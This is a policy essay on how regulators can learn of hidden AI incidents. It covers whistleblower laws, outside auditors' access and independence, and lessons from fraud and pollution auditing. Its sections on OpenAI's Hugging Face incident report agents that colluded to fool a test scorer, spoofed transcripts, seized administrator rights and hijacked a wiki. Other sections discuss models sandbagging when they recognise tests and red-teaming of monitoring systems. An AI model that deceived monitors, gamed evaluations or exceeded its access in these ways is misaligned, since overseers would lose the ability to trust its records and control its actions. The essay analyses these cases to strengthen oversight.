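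Illinois's SB 315 copies California's narrow definition of protected employees almost word for word. But the state's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith, and SB 315 extends that law to cover violations of the new act. The general law may be the one that matters, because SB 315 itself gives employees no right to sue and sets no civil penalty for retaliation.

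A broad law helps only the people who work under it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so many of their safety staff are covered by California's law, one of the narrowest in the table. Someone in San Francisco could presumably also write to the AI Office. But the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, would probably do little to protect someone whose employment contract is under Californian law.

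Under a federal law, protection would not depend on where an employee works. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with four colleagues in May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that in June 2026 the two senators offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider the Grassley bill the best of the three, but want stronger protections. LawAI considers the bill's main advance to be its protection of people who warn of a danger but cannot point to a broken law. The bill also rules out compulsory arbitration and provides for reinstatement and double back pay. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor,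 and could go to court if there was no final decision after 180 days.

Two details of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would matter a good deal for monitoring. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by the advocacy groups AIWI and CARMA, objects to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. A company that had held one meeting about the danger could argue that it had responded. The groups also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. The duty to report a critical safety incident currently comes from state law, so an employee who revealed that a developer had not reported one would not be reporting a violation of federal law. They would have to argue that the incident also involved a substantial and specific danger.

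### The dispute over who counts and what they must believe

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees, in line with the recommendations of the expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned. San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing of these protections to a few days in early September 2025. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

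Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the Public Press, arguing that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which also worry about their trade secrets. LawAI sees another advantage in protecting only a narrow class, because the people responsible for handling incidents are probably the best judges of risk and their reports should be better informed. The trade-secrets argument is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 protects reports to officials rather than to the public and exempts those reports from public-records requests.

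The argument against protecting only a narrow class of people is that others often see the problem first. LawAI points out that developers frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). SB 53 would not have protected a vendor's worker who noticed that Claude's bioweapon filters were off, or an Irregular employee who noticed that the company's hacking exercises had an open internet connection.

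It is uncertain how narrow the class of covered employees is. The act's whistleblower provisions count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only financial loss, which is broader than the definition used for incident reports. LawAI therefore thinks "covered employee" could include anyone working on information security, although a court might limit it to a small safety team. The general statute still protects employees outside the class when they report violations of law, but they have no protection when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

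The Public Press says that SB 53 does not protect warnings given before harm occurs, but this appears to be a misreading. Most of the incidents listed in the act involve actual harm, but the list determines which employees qualify, and a qualifying employee may report a foreseeable risk. The critics have a stronger case about the size of that risk, which must meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophe. Few engineers could estimate a death toll from a strange network log. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball.

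The dispute over the belief standard is mostly about employees who make honest mistakes. "Good faith" requires only that the employee sincerely believes the report, while "reasonable cause" also requires some factual basis for the belief. Luskin argues that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by demanding more than good faith, and that this will deter people with legitimate concerns and produce expensive litigation. LawAI regards "reasonable cause" as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing Californian law. The standard lets a company discipline someone who makes an accusation with no factual basis, but still protects an employee who misreads real evidence.

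LawAI's argument is stronger than Luskin's. Luskin prefers the federal bill and describes it as requiring only good faith, but the bill also protects reports of conduct the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. An engineer who has logs would usually meet either standard. The more serious defect is that SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous internal channel on good faith alone but requires reasonable cause for protection against retaliation. If an employee's report was sincere but had little evidence behind it, and the company identifies them, the company can fire them without facing a claim under that section.

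### What tips find in other industries

The best evidence on how much insiders reveal comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from securities lawsuits, screened out weak cases, and traced who had brought each fraud to light. No single group detected most of the frauds. Employees accounted for about 17 percent of detections, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

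The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners gets a higher figure with a different method. Every two years it asks its members about a fraud case they have worked on. In the 2024 edition, which covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries, 43 percent of cases came to light through a tip, about three times as many as through internal audit. Employees supplied 52 percent of the tips, and therefore exposed about 22 percent of the cases. The respondents are volunteers rather than a random sample, and many of the cases are thefts from an employer, which colleagues may be more willing to report than a crime that benefits the company.

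Both studies count only the frauds that someone discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. By comparing these companies with others, the paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. By a crude calculation, if employees account for 17 percent of detections, they would expose roughly 6 percent of all frauds.

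Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In American healthcare, someone who exposes fraud against the government can often sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Employees revealed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in the 2010 study and 14 percent of those in other industries, though other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap. Employees who revealed fraud often alleged retaliation. Of those named in the sources, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly changed.

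The SEC pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. From the programme's start in 2011 to September 2024, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. These awards show that insiders bring the agency information it values, but not how many of the cases it would have found without them.

None of the AI laws in the table offers a reward, and copying the SEC's formula would achieve little. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent share would come to at most $300,000. A safety researcher may have several times that in company shares. A reward large enough to matter would have to come from a separate fund or from much higher penalties, and it would also attract more bad reports.

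The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI regulator with a handful of staff would need a quick way to discard bulk submissions like these. Sincere mistakes are harder to deal with. Traffic from a hacking evaluation is supposed to look hostile, so an employee who sees only part of the record may mistake a planned test for a real attack and report it. The regulator has to see the logs to check, but asking the company for the logs of one run on one evening may reveal who complained. It could protect its source by requesting a month of logs from many runs, or by including the run in a routine inspection, if it has the power to do either.

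### Speaking up at AI companies

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

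Another signatory, William Saunders, told a Senate hearing that departing staff would lose all their equity if they refused to sign the agreement, which forbade them to mention its existence. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites such agreements as a reason for the federal bill. SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports to the authorities, but it does not rule out other limits on what former staff may say in public.

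The most recent dispute began on October 1, 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling such information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and that the company defended the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust".

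*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with two other advocates and firmly supportive of the researchers, gives more of their account. The three researchers say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. One had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Another says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. The third says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

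Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether OpenAI punished legitimate safety work or enforced a reasonable rule about secrets. Companies need such rules because details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers. But even if the researchers are right on every point, SB 53 might not help them, because it protects reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, not to private evaluators. Employees who work with outside evaluators therefore take a risk that they would not take by reporting to the Attorney General.

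An earlier dismissal raised the same difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues, citing the Wall Street Journal, describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the truth in either case, colleagues may conclude that speaking up is risky, and some of them may be the only people who know about the next dismissed alert.

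### When AI agents do the watching

Whistleblower channels depend on someone knowing about a problem. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now leave part of their monitoring to models. If a model wrongly closes an alert, that alert may never reach an employee who could report it.

The chance that someone reports a withheld incident could depend heavily on how many employees know about it. If each of them has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent with 20 employees (1 − 0.9^20) and 19 percent with two. Real colleagues share the same managers and fears, so their decisions are not independent and the true figure for 20 is probably lower, but it would still fall if fewer employees knew.

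Models could in principle report problems themselves, much as Mythos 5 objected to a redaction in Anthropic's August Risk Report. But whistleblower laws protect people, not models, and the developer decides what a model can see, whom it can contact and whether to retrain it. Requiring a named employee to approve the closing of every severe alert would be more dependable. This would slow the work slightly, but it would ensure that at least one person who could report a problem knew about each closure.

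### Which failures a tip can expose

Whistleblowing works best against dismissed alerts and withheld incidents, because someone at the company has already seen the problem. OpenAI's staff knew about their agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a tip at the end of June could have reached an authority in time. But a tip would have depended on someone disagreeing with the decision to let the run continue, and OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone did. Sayidali and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government about that risk. In California, the safest route might have been to report that OpenAI was violating SB 53 by not following its own published safety framework. That route is available only if the framework makes commitments specific enough for a regulator to tell whether the company has broken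 them.

The definitions also limit what an employee can expose as a withheld incident. Koch, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had not disclosed such incidents as fast as it would have liked. Someone at OpenAI presumably knew about the hijacking throughout, but if nobody was hurt, SB 53 may not have required a report, and an employee could not safely assume that the company's silence was a violation.

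An altered record can come to light in the same way if a colleague saw the change or refused to make it. An investigator then knows where to look, but needs other evidence to prove the alteration. Whistleblowers can't report most coverage gaps. Sometimes an employee knows that a system has no logging, and an outsider's tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic that contractors were using models they should not have had. But nobody knew at the time that the contractor filters were off, or that Claude had broken into real systems, so no whistleblower law would have produced a report of either.

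Missed detections are even harder for whistleblowers to report, because the monitoring has classified the activity as harmless and no employee has a reason to look at it again. A regulator therefore learns very little from receiving no tips about a developer. The staff may have nothing to report, they may be afraid to report it, or the classifier may have labeled a dangerous conversation about a toxin as harmless.

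## Secure access for outside auditors

An auditor, meaning an outsider who checks a developer's claims using non-public information, can review alerts and transcripts that no employee has complained about. How much this reveals depends on what the company lets the auditor see and for how long. Companies gave outsiders considerably more access in 2026. OpenAI let three outside investigators analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic now gives a team from METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessors have.

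### What an auditor needs to see

To find a coverage gap, an auditor has to know everywhere the company's models run and which monitoring covers each place. A diagram from the company is a start, but it only records what the company believes. Anthropic left its contractor platforms out of its February risk analysis, so a diagram drawn that month might well have left them out too. The auditor therefore also needs evidence of where the computing power goes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include compute allocation in the information that auditors should receive, along with model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. (Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, which does this kind of work.)

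Besides the classifier itself, an auditor needs the threshold for raising an alert, the list of exempt accounts, and the dates of any changes to either. Otherwise the auditor may test a configuration that the company never uses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer concludes that everyone else had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

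The auditor should read raw transcripts rather than summaries, and should include some that raised no alert, because missed detections are found among those. Raw text also lets the auditor reach a different conclusion from the monitor's. For example, an Anthropic monitor mistakenly treated Claude Mythos 5 as being in a simulation, and a summary by that monitor would have repeated the mistake.

To review dismissed alerts, the auditor needs the alert queue, including when each alert arrived, who closed it, how quickly, and why. With the underlying transcript, the auditor can reassess the alert and check whether they reach the same decision. Interviews can provide information missing from the queue. For example, an auditor would probably have had to ask OpenAI's incident-response leaders to learn that they did not know about the agents' message board in early July.

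Auditors may need access to the model itself to check a claim about dangerous capabilities. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, says that reproducing a test can require access to a model's weights. She adds that testing the model alone may miss the effect of its harness, the surrounding software that lets it carry out tasks. A weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one.

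### What secrecy costs

Developers won't give auditors copies of all this data, and they have good reasons. The usual arrangements keep the data under the company's control, and each somewhat weakens the evidence.

| Arrangement | How it protects the company | What it costs in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work on company premises | Data and documents stay in the building | The visit is short, and the company decides whether the auditor can come back |
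| Controlled terminals | The company supplies the computer, records its use and blocks copying | The auditor may lack familiar tools, and the company can see what the auditor is looking for |
| Queries on data the auditor cannot copy | The auditor submits a question and gets back a count, a summary or a few records | The auditor is less likely to stumble on something unexpected, and has to trust that the query ran on all the data |
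| Redaction rules | The auditor sees the evidence, but the company removes sensitive parts from the published report | The public has to take some conclusions on trust |

Redaction is attractive because it burdens the auditor least, but a regulator who gets only the published, redacted report learns no more than the public does. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. They suggest showing material that is too sensitive for most auditors to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The quality of the summary depends on the model that writes it, which turned out to be a serious problem at OpenAI.

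Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the most generous arrangement so far. The company announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it also decides what information falls into them, and a company under pressure could interpret the categories very broadly.

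Keeping the data on company premises also protects it from weaknesses in the auditor's own security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, and METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either case, but it treated both as near misses. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target and may be easier to breach than the developers themselves.

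### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence.

| Level | Access and confidence | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system | Frontier AI generally, as a baseline |
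| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | The developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Early pilots at the leading companies |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Later pilots at the leading companies |

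In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Until AAL-4 is feasible, no audit of a frontier developer can rule out that the company is deceiving the auditor in some important way. AAL-2 may be enough for a regulator worried about honest mistakes, but not for one who suspects that a company has withheld an incident or altered a record.

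The levels also don't indicate how long a finding stays true. The paper argues that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its models and software. It says auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding should lapse automatically when an assumption fails. For monitoring, one obvious assumption is that the same accounts are still exempt from the classifiers.

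### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of an outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published on August 26.

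OpenAI set the period in scope, June 26 to July 13, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the ExploitGym test contributed to the behaviour. The period excluded the message boards of May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

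None of the seven questions was about OpenAI's monitoring. The June 27 alert that staff dismissed fell within the period under investigation, but the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope. The investigators had no mandate to judge why staff let the run continue or why nobody noticed the attack. A regulator can therefore learn a lot about the agents' behavior from the best-documented outside investigation of a frontier developer, but very little about how well the company monitored them.

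Getting the data took most of the three visits. For the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find the attackers but a poor way to learn what else the agents were doing. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back a third time and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

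Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. They learned from the larger dataset that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating by giving hundreds of assignments to others.

They also tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the dataset captured a bit over 90 percent of that activity because many transcripts had small pieces missing. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so a determined company could have altered both to match, but the check would catch an accidental omission.

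The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The company told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would behave the same way again.

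### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than trying to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

The most worrying finding for anyone who relies on transcripts is that some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of this spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. Every case they noticed was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

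OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless OpenAI meant only edits made to logs after the event, which the investigators did not see succeed either. Apart from this apparent discrepancy, it is hard to tell what the investigators found that OpenAI would not have disclosed, because the two reports came out on the same day, OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, and the investigators had not seen that report in advance.

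The three investigators could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies but are not confident that they would have caught them. They also say that they could not have done an investigation of this size in the time without AI.

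### Was it independent?

There is a fair case that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, selected the transcripts, supplied the model that analysed them, and could redact any non-public information from the published report. It let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than a hundred, and it removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

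METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It says these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

In OpenAI's favour, METR took no fee, and the company provided far more data than it had at first, at a busy time. METR also states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions other than those the report discloses. The findings were also unflattering to OpenAI. The objection is a poor reason to dismiss them, but it is a serious criticism of the investigation's scope. The investigation did not cover three questions that METR had earlier proposed for work of this kind: whether an incident is part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse in other circumstances, and how training produced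 the behaviour.

### Attacking the monitors for three weeks

Two other METR projects in 2026 looked at monitoring directly. METR reports that in March one of its employees finished three weeks of red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee also found several new weaknesses.

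These exercises suit a regulator's question better than the Hugging Face investigation, because they start from the monitoring and test how an agent could get past it. However, a list of vulnerabilities shows only that some misbehaviour could escape detection, not how much does. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes work on methods for measuring how effective automated monitoring is, so the people best placed to do this were still developing the tools a year ago.

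### Checking claims about dangerous capabilities

METR has also reviewed a series of Anthropic's reports on what its models could do. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR again had the unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

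The next review was less favourable. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR thought was little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

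An outsider can find this kind of flaw without access to logs, but checking whether the underlying numbers are right takes more than careful reading. In its February review, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was justified in leaving non-public evidence out of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight and expected later engagements to have different terms.

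METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved much more work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. That is around 135 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI.

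METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

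### A disagreement over a factor of two

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

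The wording matters because Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement wasn't false, and SB 53's ban on misleading claims probably wouldn't cover it. But a regulator who read only the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic's own analysts were.

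The public can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This safeguard at least lets readers know how much of the argument is missing.

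In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR's redactions hide a stronger argument than the one it could publish, and he wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to read it. His proposal makes sense either way. Keeping trade secrets from competitors is a reason to redact a public report, but a weak reason to withhold the same pages from a regulator that can protect them.

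For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately, according to its summary, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Solaiman notes that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and using one team for all four companies makes this easier. Each company got a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one.

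### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests are reliable only if the model tries to do well. A model that recognises it is being tested may hold back on a dangerous task or behave better than usual, so a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it chose not to show it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

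Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they suspect a test, so auditors who can read it can catch some of these cases. METR noticed this in GPT-5 in 2025, when OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also discussed in their reasoning how to falsify their transcripts, apparently without expecting the scorer to read it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. Auditors could lose this evidence if models learn that auditors read their reasoning, or become able to recognise a test without writing it down.

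The problem also affects checks on the monitoring. If an auditor asks a model to misbehave to see whether the monitor notices, the model may do so more clumsily than it otherwise would, which makes it easier to catch. If the monitor is itself a model, it might recognise a staged alert and examine it more carefully. Transcripts of ordinary work are better evidence because the model had less reason to think it was being tested. Even these are imperfect, since Claude mistook real computers for simulated ones in Anthropic's hacking exercises.

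### Which failures access can expose

Secure access is most useful for checking alerts that the company dismissed. The company has already flagged the event and recorded its decision, so an auditor who can see the alert queue and the transcripts can check that decision. Auditors can also find missed detections, but only by reading transcripts that nobody flagged, and there are far too many to read them all.

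An auditor can find a coverage gap if the company stored the records without examining them. Sometimes the auditor's request is enough to reveal the gap, as when Anthropic found its January incident while assembling transcripts for METR. The company's first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts without reaching the incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If nobody kept a record, as on the computing cluster where an agent deleted other people's jobs, an auditor can at most establish that the record is missing.

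Withheld incidents are harder for a regulator to discover. An auditor could compare the company's internal incident files with its reports to the state, but would have to know that the files exist, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent the auditor from telling the regulator about a discrepancy.

Outside auditors are least able to detect altered records, because they usually see only the copy the company provides. OpenAI assured the investigators that its transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. However, OpenAI collected the message-board data on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed the messages, but it could not rule this out.

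A short visit makes these problems worse because the auditor has little time to discover what is missing. If the investigators had left OpenAI for good after their first two days, they would have had only the 285 transcripts that the company had picked. They got the rest because they asked and OpenAI agreed, but a company with something to hide could have refused to let them return.

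## Who appoints and pays auditors, and what penalties follow

In most industries with outside audits, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and it can hire a different one the next year. Auditors therefore depend on clients who prefer favorable reports. This can distort the results even if no one takes a bribe, because auditors who write harsh reports lose clients to those who write lenient ones. After a few years, the lenient auditors conduct most of the audits.

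AI auditors are especially exposed to this pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many are small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Refusing fees helps only partly. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and OpenAI's credits to analyse the data. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research called this kind of tension "pretty concerning". Redwood could, by the commenter's account, survive losing its official relationships with developers, but an auditor whose whole business depends on access could not.

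### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this conflict of interest matters and can be fixed comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants.

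The researchers left about half of the plants under the old system. For the rest, they changed several things together:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
2. A common pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
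4. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

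The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Honest reports evidently gave those plants a reason to expect the regulator to act against them.

The experiment cannot show which change helped most, because the plants received them all together. It also had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas random assignment would achieve little with a handful of frontier developers and perhaps three or four qualified auditors. Anyone with the right probe can also remeasure a chimney's smoke, but no standard instrument exists for judging whether a developer's classifiers work. The common pool of funds and the repeat checks would transfer more easily. A state could fund the pool through a levy on developers, and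 a second team could re-examine part of the first team's work even if only two teams existed.

### What inspectors find when they check financial auditors

Supporters of AI audits usually cite accountancy as their model. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on the books they approve, and that one fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving them. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half for consulting. Accounting firms also reviewed one another's work at the time, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review shortly after Enron went bankrupt.

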